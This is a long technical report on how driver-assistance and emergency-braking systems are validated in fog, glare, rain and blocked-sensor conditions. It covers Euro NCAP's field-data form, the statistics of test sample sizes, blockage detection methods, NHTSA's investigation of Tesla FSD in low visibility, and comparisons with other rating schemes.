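The training dataset is the weakest source, because software usually does better on images it was trained on than on new ones, and the form does not require manufacturers to keep some recordings out of training for testing. Fleet insight covers by far the most driving, but for a new car model it has to come from older models, whose windscreens and bumpers may affect the sensors differently.

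The dataset includes little information about bad weather. It records the sky as either clear or cloudy, and has no rows for fog, falling rain, low sun or dirty sensors. It also gives a separate percentage for each condition, so the overlap between conditions is unknown. If a manufacturer drove 1 million kilometres, 20% of them at night and 10% on wet roads, the distance on wet roads at night could be anything from zero to 100,000 kilometres.

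The performance figures have a similar problem, because the manufacturer enters one detection rate for each source of evidence, not one for each condition. Detection rate is the percentage of relevant objects that the system correctly identifies, where "relevant" means that the object might trigger AEB. Suppose a car detects 99% of relevant pedestrians in clear air but only 50% in fog, and that 0.5% of its encounters with them happen in fog. Its overall rate is 0.995 × 99% + 0.005 × 50% = 98.8%, only about 0.2 percentage points below its rate in clear air.

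Classification accuracy, which the form defines as "precision" in identifying relevant objects, overlaps with detection rate. The false positive rate covers AEB activations for objects that do not exist or are outside the car's path. Its definition does not specify a denominator, so one manufacturer could report false activations per million kilometres and another as a share of all activations.

The clips are the only part of the form that must show a particular condition. A manufacturer that claims everything has to supply 93 clips, about 5 to 8 minutes of video in total. But rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture count as a single layer, so three clips of light rain would meet the stated minimum for pedestrians in bad weather.

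The clips must show that the system classifies the road user, but they don't have to show the distance at which it does so. At 50 km/h, a car covers 42 metres in 3 seconds. A clip of that length could show a pedestrian whom the software recognises only 12 metres away, too late for the car to stop. The manufacturer also declares that the car's collision avoidance strategy stays the same as in the Euro NCAP tests. This rules out software that deliberately brakes less in fog, but late detection can cause a collision even if the strategy is unchanged. Adding the detection distance to each description would take little effort and give Euro NCAP much more information.

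### What changed in July 2026, and what the form does not require

Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2025), published that October, has almost the same fields as the earlier form. It has 32 combinations of layer and road user, down from 40. Some of the earlier combinations made little sense, such as a lane boundary in the glare of oncoming headlamps.

The introduction changed more. The 2025 version states that the function "shall in no case be fully unavailable" and accepts some degradation without an explanation. The 2026 version still accepts degradation short of full unavailability, but the manufacturer must now justify it technically and with evidence. Euro NCAP also expects proof that the manufacturer has exposed the function to the relevant conditions and evaluated it there.

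The 2026 version explicitly allows a manufacturer to leave some fields blank, particularly if the information is unavailable or commercially sensitive, and to offer evidence in another format. Euro NCAP judges whether the manufacturer has made "reasonable and appropriate efforts" to validate the function. It does not hold the figures to prescribed thresholds or compare them directly between manufacturers.

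The figures are not directly comparable if manufacturers define relevant pedestrians differently. Suppose two identical cars detect every pedestrian within 30 metres and half of those between 30 and 60 metres. A manufacturer that counts only pedestrians within 30 metres as relevant would report 100%, while one that counts them up to 60 metres would report 75% if both distance bands contained equally many. A common threshold would therefore reward the narrower definition. Euro NCAP could solve this by setting a single definition, but it has not done so.

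Euro NCAP also expects "high availability" without giving a figure. An average over all driving would not be enough. If fog accounts for 0.5% of driving and the function switches itself off in all of it, its average availability is still 99.5%.

Euro NCAP has tightened its rules for manufacturers' simulations and track results but has not changed its text on field data. Euro NCAP (2025) accepted either simulations or the manufacturer's own track results for combinations too fast or dangerous for routine track tests, without specifying how to select the cases. In July 2026, Euro NCAP began selecting the cases at random, required a standard data format and reserved the right to test any claimed case itself.

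### What three clips can prove

Suppose that Euro NCAP wants to know how often a car fails to detect a pedestrian in fog in time to brake. If the failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. The approximation is good for large n but poor for very small n, as the table shows.

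| Independent encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three successes in randomly chosen encounters are therefore compatible with a 63% failure rate. This also limits what independent researchers can learn from a few runs. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes drives with mud on the windscreen, raindrops and sun glare, with three runs in each condition. The study took more than 48 hours of driving over several months, but three successful runs in one condition would leave the same 63% bound.

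A manufacturer's clips prove even less, because the manufacturer chooses them. A car that fails in 99% of its encounters in fog still has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least three times in 1,000 independent encounters, which is enough to fill the form. The clips show that the system can work in fog, but they don't rule out that it almost always fails.

More test runs reduce the uncertainty in a failure rate only slowly. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested AEB on two cars at the Dutch vehicle authority's track in Lelystad. In 20 runs towards a stationary dummy car at up to 70 km/h, the system stopped the car 16 times and the safety driver had to step in 4 times. The failure rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%.

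The sample was also too small to show whether speed mattered. Cellina and colleagues estimated that each extra km/h raised the odds of failure by 3.9%, with an interval from a 5.9% reduction to a 14.7% increase. Over 10 km/h, the odds could nearly halve or almost quadruple. The team rightly warns against concluding from this that speed has no effect.

### How many encounters with fog are enough

To show with 95% confidence that a car misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in fog, a manufacturer needs 2,995 independent encounters without a miss, or about 4,740 if it plans the test to allow for one miss. The number needed without a miss is roughly 3 divided by the maximum miss rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives values from 2.99 to 9.21 to use in place of the 3, depending on the confidence required. At 99% confidence, the value is 4.6, so the manufacturer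 needs about 4,600 encounters without a miss.

A good car can still fail such a test, because one that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 2,995 encounters. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore uses samples large enough to give a sufficiently good system at least an 80% chance of passing.

How far the cars must drive depends on how often they meet pedestrians in fog. If, for example, a car has one relevant encounter every 10 kilometres and 0.5% of its driving is in fog, it has one encounter in fog every 2,000 kilometres. Collecting 2,995 of these would take about 6 million kilometres of driving. A test fleet of 50 cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would need more than two years to cover that distance, but 100,000 customers' cars, each driving 12,000 kilometres a year, would cover it in two days.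 Large manufacturers can therefore collect enough encounters if the cars record them.

Similar arithmetic applies to false braking, for which the international standard ISO 21448 gives an example. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how it sets the distance that a car must drive without a single false activation:

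distance = −ln(α) ÷ tolerated rate

Here α is the accepted risk of passing a system that is not good enough. In the standard's example, AEB may not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end crashes. If drivers caused one such crash per million kilometres, the car would have to drive 3 million kilometres without false braking at α = 5%. This criterion is cautious because most false braking does not cause a crash. If only 1 in 100 false activations caused a crash, the tolerated rate would be 100 times higher and the required distance would fall to 30,000 kilometres.

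A manufacturer that records a false activation cannot just keep driving until the average looks acceptable. Suppose it plans to drive 3 million kilometres with no false activations, records one, and extends the test to 4.74 million kilometres, the distance required by a plan that allows one. The chance that a system exactly at the tolerated limit passes then rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extensions under this kind of test. The form has no field for the test plan, so Euro NCAP cannot tell from it whether the manufacturer fixed the distance in advance.

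Engineers can reduce the driving needed by estimating separately how often cars meet pedestrians in fog and how often the system misses them. If a car meets one every 2,000 kilometres and the system misses 1 in 1,000, it misses one pedestrian every 2 million kilometres. Engineers can measure the miss rate where fog is common and the frequency of encounters in ordinary driving. To be 95% confident in the product of the two rates, they can estimate each rate with 97.5% confidence.

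Deliberately choosing difficult routes is riskier, because the encounters may not resemble those of customers. Betschinske and colleagues see serious threats to the validity of this method. They assessed ten ways to reduce field testing of assisted and automated driving and concluded that none could fully replace it. That conclusion runs against the interest of their funder, the supplier Continental, which would benefit from less testing.

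### Why millions of frames can prove little

The 3 ÷ n rule requires independent encounters, but a manufacturer may count video frames instead. Frames are not independent, because software that recognises a pedestrian in one frame will probably do so in the next, when almost nothing has changed. If a camera produces 20 images a second and follows each of 30 pedestrians for 5 seconds, it records 3,000 frames. Counting each frame as an encounter would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, whereas the 30 actual encounters give an upper bound of 9.5%.

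Encounters can be correlated too. If a manufacturer collects 3,000 on 60 foggy mornings, the 50 encounters on each morning share the same fog, and often the same car and streets. A common correction is:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of encounters in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With m = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 encounters provide about as much information as 508 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

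Distance driven can be misleading in the same way. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a developer can accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads. A million foggy kilometres on a motorway without pedestrians provide no evidence of how well a system detects pedestrians in fog.

Missing ground truth is harder to correct for. To calculate a detection rate, engineers have to know how many road users the system missed. But in fog, a customer's car usually has only its own degraded sensors to record them. If the car misses a pedestrian and the driver stops in time, the pedestrian may not appear in the log.

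Suppose a car passes 1,000 relevant pedestrians in fog. It detects 600 of them early enough to brake and another 100 too late, and never detects the other 300. If the manufacturer counts only the 700 pedestrians in its log, it reports that the car detected 86% in time (600 ÷ 700), when the true rate is 60%. Collecting more data from the same sensors would make the 86% more precise but no more accurate. Hard braking by the driver can reveal some of the missed pedestrians, but not those who waited at the kerb.

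An additional reference sensor can help, but it also has limits. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (Cellina, Kriston and colleagues, 2026) reports a Joint Research Centre motorway test in which the most precise kind of satellite position was available for both vehicles at once in only 2.3% of the recorded data. The researchers relied on lidar instead, which had a typical position error of 0.83 metres. Dense fog would also have reduced the lidar's range.

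Researchers can also record the same place in good and bad weather. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) cites two such datasets. ACDC pairs images taken in adverse conditions with clear views of the same scene, and CATS-V2V has ten drives at each of ten locations, all matched to the same detailed map. This method works well for lane markings and signs, which stay in place, but less well for pedestrians, who will have moved by the next visit.

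### Why Euro NCAP accepts evidence it cannot check

Palao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on manufacturers' evidence makes the programme "not fully independent" for some perception layers. They say this reliance is necessary because physical tests alone cannot yet assess certain factors reliably and on a large scale. They describe the arrangement as transitional and maintain that Euro NCAP remains impartial.

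Experience with artificial rain shows that the difficulties they describe are real. If Euro NCAP waited for a repeatable fog test, manufacturers would have less reason to collect data on fog. Even a weak form has some value, because a manufacturer that has never driven its system in fog will struggle to supply the clips. Bad weather is also worth about 1 of 100 points, so demanding 3,000 encounters for every layer and road user would be excessive.

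Fog is difficult to produce, but that does not explain why the manufacturer chooses the clips. Euro NCAP could choose them itself without building any new equipment, and it already selects cases at random when a track test is too dangerous.

### Five ways to strengthen the evidence

The table compares how well five possible remedies deal with the main weaknesses.

| Remedy | Prevents selective evidence | Reveals missed road users | Independent of the manufacturer |
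|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Shared test data | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Raw logs | If complete | If someone labels them | Partly |
| Random requests | Yes | Only with the right sampling | Partly |
| Independent road tests | Yes | With reference sensors | Yes |

Requesting recordings at random would bring the largest improvement for the least effort. For example, the manufacturer would list all its cars' encounters with pedestrians in fog, and Euro NCAP would randomly choose which recordings to see. If 59 independent, randomly chosen encounters contained no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 5%. A manufacturer must now supply 93 clips for a full set of claims, which is more than 59, but the 59 would cover only pedestrians in fog.

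The list of pedestrians must not depend on the system under test, or it will omit those the car missed. Euro NCAP could instead choose random moments when the wipers were running fast or a nearby weather station recorded fog, and have someone count the pedestrians in the video. Viewers may also miss people in dense fog, but they would find many that the software missed.

Raw logs would allow a fuller check, because Euro NCAP could recount the encounters and measure the detection distance. But complete logs would be impractically large. *Real-World Perturbation Testing* reports more than 600 gigabytes of data from its 48 hours of driving, or about 12.5 gigabytes an hour. At that rate and an average speed of 40 km/h, driving 6 million kilometres would produce nearly 2 million gigabytes. Keeping only the ten seconds around each of 3,000 encounters would reduce this to about 100 gigabytes. Manufacturers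 would still have to blur faces and number plates, and might object to revealing how their sensors work.

An audit would avoid much of that objection because the data could stay with the manufacturer. An auditor could check how the company defined a relevant pedestrian, whether it had trained the software on the same recordings, and whether its staff could reproduce the reported figures. The auditor should also choose a sample to recount. Otherwise, the auditor could confirm that the company followed its procedure but not notice that the procedure misses people.

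Shared test data would make results comparable, since every system would process the same scenes. *Learning Capability Boundaries* tests detection software this way. It keeps the labelled scenes the same, varies the weather and light, and maps the conditions in which each detector still meets a common requirement. Complete cars are harder to test like this. Each car model has its own camera, lens and mounting height, and software trained for one may do badly on another's images for reasons unrelated to weather or light. A test that used only images would also leave out radar. And if Euro NCAP published the scenes, manufacturers could train their software on them.

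Independent road tests are the only remedy that does not require the manufacturer to take part. *Beyond the Proving Ground* describes a test of a system that changes lanes for the driver, using three cars on the A31 motorway in France. One car approached the test car from behind in the next lane, so the test car should sometimes have stayed in its lane. UN Regulation 79 sets the minimum distance between the two cars for a lane change, which is about 33 metres when the car changing lanes is travelling at 110 km/h and the one approaching at 120.

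The team started 27 lane changes, and the car completed 18. In 6 of the 18, the other car was closer than the minimum distance, and in 3 of these the shortfall was too large for measurement error to explain. The testers did not find any of the 6 dangerous. All 6 happened outside the conditions of the regulation's track test, which requires the car to refuse only one lane change, at less than 100 km/h. The public-road test found behaviour that the approval test was not designed to detect.

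The method would suit lane support in rain or low sun, and could show whether a function stays available. It would suit emergency braking less well, because testers cannot safely send a pedestrian in front of a car in fog, and a few days of ordinary driving would produce too few encounters to support a claim of a low failure rate. The best combination for weather would therefore be random requests for recordings, an audit of how the manufacturer compiled them, and road drives to check availability and false braking.

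### Who is asking for stronger evidence

Public researchers are pressing for tests that do not need the manufacturer's cooperation. The Joint Research Centre proposes its motorway method for market surveillance, in which authorities check cars already on sale. It has also published the data from its braking tests in Lelystad so others can repeat the analysis. Neither study covers fog or rain, but together they show that a public body can test production cars and release the results.

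The road safety group ETSC welcomed Euro NCAP's decision to check speed-limit information independently on real roads from 2026. It argued that drivers will accept such systems only if they work in the "real world". The same argument applies to cameras in rain, although checking a speed sign is much easier than checking emergency braking.

The strongest demand comes from NHTSA, a regulator investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, describes an investigation covering about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras.

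On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One concerned an internal document about radar, which Tesla had removed from some models in 2021. The agency asked for the related messages, technical documents, test records and underlying data by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day if Tesla did not respond. Euro NCAP can refuse to give points for a claim, but it cannot compel a manufacturer to hand over recordings of the encounters in which its car failed.

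## Checking that a system notices when it cannot see

A driver can compensate for a camera that can't see, but only if they know about it. Driver assistance systems therefore need software that monitors the sensors and, when they deteriorate, warns the driver and either slows the car or hands back control. This software can fail too, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns such failures.

### How software detects blockage and low visibility

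The simplest check on a camera measures sharpness. In a clear image, brightness changes abruptly at the edges of cars, kerbs and lane markings, while mud, water and fog smooth these changes out. The software averages the strength of the edges and reports a fault if the average stays too low for several seconds. However, the average depends on the scene. Suppose that, through a clean lens, a busy street scores 100 and an empty motorway scores 30. With half the lens covered, the street still scores about 50, so a threshold high enough to detect the blockage would also raise a false alarm on the motorway.

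Engineers can reduce this problem by dividing the image into tiles and tracking each one over time. As the car moves, the scene flows across the image but mud stays in place, so a tile that hardly changes over a kilometre may be blocked. Tiles showing sky also hardly change, so the method can mistake them for dirty ones. It can also miss a film of dirt that builds up evenly over weeks, because no clean tile is left for comparison.

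A car 100 metres ahead appears only about 1 degree wide, so a patch of glare 2 degrees across can hide it. If the camera's view is 52 degrees wide and 30 degrees high, that patch fills about 0.2% of the image and barely changes any measure taken over the whole image. The software therefore has to check the road ahead separately from the rest of the scene.

The software can estimate visibility in fog from the farthest lane marking or stretch of road that is still visible. This works poorly at night because an unlit road is not visible beyond the reach of the headlamps, even without fog.

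A moving radar normally receives a steady stream of echoes from guard rails, signs, parked cars and the road itself. If the number or strength of these echoes drops sharply, ice or dirt may be covering the radar. An open road with nothing beside it also returns few echoes, so the software may not be able to distinguish the two cases until the car reaches a stretch with more objects. A partial loss is harder to detect, since a film of water can shorten the radar's range while nearby objects still return plenty of signal.

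Comparing sensors gives stronger evidence. If the camera normally detects 95% of the vehicles that the radar reports within 100 metres, but has detected only 12 of the last 20, something is probably wrong with the camera. A single mismatch is weak evidence, because the radar may have reported a ghost echo. The comparison also needs traffic, because on an empty road at night neither sensor detects a vehicle, whether or not it is working. A car with only cameras can compare them with one another, but fog affects them all.

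Some carmakers train software to recognise bad visibility directly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency's July letter to Tesla, names two such functions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train these functions, and what score triggers them. A classifier trained mostly on fog may not recognise dust, and one trained on severe cases may react only when the image is nearly useless.

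### When a missed object leaves no trace

Perception software attaches a confidence score to each object it detects, and falling scores can indicate poor visibility. But an object the software misses has no score. Suppose a camera detects ten nearby vehicles with a confidence of 0.9 each and ten distant ones at 0.6, for an average of 0.75. Fog then hides the distant vehicles and lowers the nearby scores to 0.85. The average rises to 0.85, although the camera no longer detects half the vehicles.

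If the software has been tracking a vehicle and the track ends in the middle of the lane, with no exit or turning nearby, the software has evidence that it has lost something. If it never detected the vehicle, there is no track to end, and the software cannot distinguish the scene from an empty road.

A system can require positive evidence that the road is clear. The software treats a stretch of road as free only if it can identify the road surface there, so a hidden vehicle shows up as a gap in the visible road. The car can then limit its speed so that it can stop within the visible distance. On a slippery road, with braking at 5 m/s² and a half-second delay, a visible distance of 150 metres allows about 131 km/h, 75 metres allows 90 km/h and 40 metres allows 64 km/h. The method is deliberately cautious, so it also slows the car for shadows, crests and wet patches that hide nothing. It can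 still fail if the software mistakes a pale lorry in fog for road.

### Euro NCAP's system failure test

Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems* (2026) includes the most concrete published test of this kind. It applies to cars that combine adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and produces a grade separate from the star rating. The manufacturer first states in a questionnaire how blocking each sensor should affect the system. The laboratory then covers the sensors one at a time with a material that lets no signal through, such as radar-absorbing material for a radar.

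| When the laboratory covers the sensor | What the system must do | Points | Extra points for a visual warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the car starts | Refuse to engage after a 2-minute drive | 8 | 2 |
| While moving, with assistance off | Refuse to engage 2 minutes later | 4 | 1 |
| While moving, with assistance on | Cancel within 2 minutes | 8 | 2 |

In the first two cases, the warning must appear within 5 minutes of the attempt to engage the system. In the third, it must appear within 5 minutes after the sensor is covered. The laboratory repeats the tests on cameras and lidars with half the view covered, choosing the left or right half at random.

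A manufacturer can instead declare that the system loses no performance without the sensor, perhaps because another sensor takes over. The laboratory then checks the claim with the sensor covered. For speed control, the car must avoid a stationary car at the highest speed at which it avoided one before, and for steering, it must repeat a lane-keeping test. Success earns 20 of the 25 points, and a message to the driver earns the other 5. The check is demanding, but the car may delay the message until the next time the driver starts it, so the driver does not know until then that the backup is gone.

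The time limits are generous. When the laboratory covers a sensor on a moving car, the car is going 30 km/h or less, so it travels at most a kilometre in 2 minutes, compared with 4.3 kilometres at 130 km/h on a motorway. Euro NCAP is much stricter about the camera that watches the driver. To earn points for monitoring distraction, the assistance must switch off within 10 seconds after that camera is completely blocked. A blocked view of the driver is no easier to recognise than a blocked view of the road, so the twelvefold difference is hard to justify on technical grounds.

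An opaque cover is also the easiest kind of blockage to detect. The half-cover test is harder because much of the image remains normal, but the cover's edge is sharp and does not move. The test as a whole does not include fog, low sun, water or a thin film of dirt, which all leave the camera with some image. A system could pass every part with a basic check for black pixels and missing echoes.

### What the test is worth in the grade

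The test is worth 25 of the 100 points in Safety Backup, a category that also covers collision avoidance and how the car responds to a sleeping or unresponsive driver. The other category, Assistance Competence, is also worth 100 points. Its score is the lower of two scores, one for how well the car assists and one for how well it keeps the driver engaged. The top grade, "Very Good", requires 160 of the combined 200 points.

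A car that scored zero in the system failure test could therefore still reach 175 of the 200 points and get the top grade. A car loses fewer points for failing to detect a single covered sensor, because the test's points are divided equally among the sensors. A car with one camera and five radars would lose about 4 points if it failed to detect that its front camera was blocked.

Euro NCAP gives a few more points if the car tells the driver when bad conditions or a blocked sensor reduce assistance. A change in the main display earns 1.25 points, and a sound or vibration earns 2.5. The test driver checks these signals on the road, where the conditions needed to trigger them may not occur that day.

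None of this affects the star rating. A car with assisted driving can earn driver-monitoring points in the star rating only if it scores at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half for how its steering yields to the driver. Euro NCAP could add the system failure test to that rule without designing a new test.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171 requires a system to go to stand-by and notify the driver as soon as it detects that it has crossed one of its declared limits. This is faster than Euro NCAP's 2 minutes, but the requirement applies only once the system detects the problem.

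The definitions have the same weakness. UNECE defines active mode as the state in which the system "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver. A system that fails to recognise fog beyond its declared limits still fits this definition. According to the introduction, a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver must stay in control. This is realistic about the technology, but it demands the most from drivers when the system gives them no warning.

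A manufacturer that states a detection range must allow for sensor wear over the vehicle's lifetime. A collision counts as "safety-critical" if it injures someone badly enough to need medical help, or sets off an airbag, while the system is on or in stand-by. The crash therefore still counts if the system goes to stand-by a second before impact. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA avoids missing such crashes by counting any in which the system was engaged during the preceding 15 seconds.

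GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal of 22 May 2026 to amend the rules on detecting a system's limits and on steering support when the system reaches them.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, it developed software to detect when the cameras had deteriorated. Without radar, this software could not check the cameras against a different type of sensor.

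NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency asked broadly whether FSD could perform in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it was alleging more narrowly that FSD's degradation detection fails to recognise a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

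NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the agency's preliminary evaluation on 18 March. The agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A vehicle that was never detected is the harder case, because the monitoring software has no broken track to react to.

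Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla has an interest in a favorable estimate, but its own analysis was that the update might have affected only 3 of the 9 crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the camera sensor, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the detection update or which cars had it.

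On the same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall, according to its companion summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. They include all Teslas since model year 2016 that can run FSD, from the Model S to the Cybertruck. The agency is concerned about the updated detection software as well as the original.

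Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a failure rate. The count is probably too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The distance driven with FSD in fog or glare is also unknown. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that will not show how much of the driving took place in poor visibility. The evidence for a defect is the pattern in the crashes, in which the warning came too late or not at all.

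In its July letter, NHTSA asks more searching questions than any in Euro NCAP's form for field data. It asks for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, then to issue an alert, and then to disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise. But the letter's definition of reduced visibility covers only what the car cannot clear, and a footnote gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlamps may deal with.

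NHTSA also asks Tesla for the studies behind its 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Electrek (2026) describes this as softening the warning drivers get when the system cannot see. A silent yellow message is of little use to someone who is looking away from the screen, though Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as drivers growing tired of false alarms.

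The letter also suggests that the drivers may not have known they had to step in. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have less reason to watch the road when visibility gets worse.

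According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla asked for six weeks beyond the August deadline to answer 8 of the 24 requests, and the agency agreed the next day. The eight include the requests about photon counting, the internal radar document, the crash details, the driver alerts and false braking, so the most important answers were not due until 23 September. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation since.

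### How early a warning must come

A warning helps only if the driver has time to act on it. The table shows how far a car travels between the warning and stopping if the driver brakes at 7 m/s². The shortest reaction time, 1.2 seconds, is that of Euro NCAP's braking robot. The other two are assumed values for a driver who first has to look up and work out what is wrong.

| Speed | Reaction of 1.2 s | Reaction of 2.5 s | Reaction of 4 s |
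|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 49 m | 69 m |
| 100 km/h | 88 m | 125 m | 166 m |
| 130 km/h | 136 m | 183 m | 238 m |

Suppose a car at 100 km/h turns into low sun and its camera loses sight of a stationary car 150 metres ahead. If the system warns the driver immediately and the driver reacts in 2.5 seconds, the car stops with 25 metres to spare. At 100 km/h the car covers 25 metres in 0.9 seconds, so the software has that long to recognise the glare. If it takes 1 second, the car hits the stationary one at 21 km/h. If it takes 2 seconds, the impact speed is 74 km/h, and if it takes 3, the cars collide before the driver brakes.

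Monitoring software that waits several seconds to confirm a fault is therefore too slow for this case, however accurate it is. A limit of 2 minutes suits mud that builds up over a journey, but in that time a car at 100 km/h could travel 3.3 kilometres with a covered camera.

Drivers who are watching the road may see the stationary car and brake without a warning. The warning matters most for drivers who are not watching, who are also the slowest to react. In fog, the driver cannot see far either. A driver who can see only 50 metres and takes 2.5 seconds to react can stop within that distance only from about 51 km/h or less. If the car enters the fog at 100 km/h and hands over control there, the driver cannot stop within 50 metres even by reacting instantly.

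### Switching off or carrying on

A system that warns earlier also gives more false warnings. Suppose the camera is badly degraded for 10 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software detects 9 of these but also raises an alarm in 2% of the clear minutes. About 20 of its 29 alarms would be false. With a higher threshold, it might detect only 6 of the 10 degraded minutes and raise 5 false alarms. Drivers would trust the second system more, but it would miss four degraded minutes instead of one. In its letter, NHTSA asks about this tradeoff, including how much detection Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking and slowing in poor visibility.

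When a system switches off in poor visibility, the driver has more to do just when the road is hardest to see, and a driver who does not notice the change may believe that the car is still steering. Frequent interruptions also irritate drivers, but they remind them that the system has limits. Drivers who have used a system for months without having to take over are less prepared the first time they must.

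The right response to weak perception depends on the function. Automatic emergency braking should keep working, because the driver is not relying on it from moment to moment and late braking is usually better than none. Lane centring and cruise control should warn the driver early, with a sound or vibration, and reduce what they do, because their smooth operation in fog suggests to the driver that nothing is wrong.

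A system that detects poor visibility could limit what it does before handing over to the driver. It could slow the car to suit the distance it can see, leave a longer gap, stop changing lanes and require the driver's hands on the wheel, then hand over at low speed if visibility gets worse. The car should slow gradually, because the traffic behind may not expect it. A false alarm would then reduce the car's speed by a few km/h instead of causing a sudden handover, which would let engineers set a lower threshold for responding to poor visibility.

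In Euro NCAP's system failure test, a car whose performance suffers when a sensor is covered gets no credit for slowing down or increasing the gap unless it also cancels the assistance within 2 minutes. Another part of the same protocol already gives points for a milder response, leaving a longer gap when the driver nods off.

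## How other rating programmes and regulations treat the same conditions

Other programmes test many of the same conditions as Euro NCAP, but with different speeds, light levels and pass marks. Most now check whether a car brakes for a pedestrian in the dark, but fewer test with headlamp glare or roadside clutter. Like Euro NCAP, the American and Australasian programmes run no track tests of braking in rain or fog. The legal minimums differ even more. The UN rule has no test in darkness, while the US standard will require cars to avoid pedestrians on an unlit track.

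In the table, "none" means the scheme has no test of the condition or excludes it, and "uncertain" means there is no firm information either way. The speeds are the highest at which the scheme tests automatic braking for pedestrians.

| Scheme | Darkness | Glare | Obstruction | Clutter | Rain or fog | Blocked sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP and ANCAP | Pedestrians, 60 km/h | Field data; headlamp test on request | Child, cyclist, car and motorcycle | Field data; track test on request | Field data | Field data on dirt and ice; Euro NCAP also covers sensors for a separate assistance grade |
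| IIHS, pedestrians | Adult, 60 km/h | None | Child, by day | None | None | None |
| IIHS, vehicles ahead | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| US government rating | Pedestrians, about 60 km/h | None | Child, by day | None | None | None |
| JNCAP (Japan) | Pedestrians, 60 km/h | Oncoming headlamps | Pedestrian behind vehicles | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| C-NCAP (China) | Pedestrians, 60 km/h | Uncertain | Crossing vehicle | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
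| UN Regulation 152 | None | None | None | None | None | Warning required |
| US standard FMVSS 127 | Pedestrians, 65 km/h | None | Child, by day | None | None | Warning required |

### Night tests and headlamps in the IIHS rating

IIHS runs its adult pedestrian tests only at night. Its *Front crash prevention* describes two of them. In one, the adult walks across the road as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h). In the other, the adult stands near the edge of the lane, facing away from the car, which approaches at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h). IIHS runs a third test only in daylight, in which a child runs out from behind parked vehicles as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph.

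IIHS averages the speed reduction over three runs at each speed, converts it to points, and rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The two crossing tests count for more than the test with the standing adult because crossing crashes are more common. In the 37 mph test, the car also earns points for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before impact. Cars that rely on radar alone may take every test by day, since light does not affect radar.

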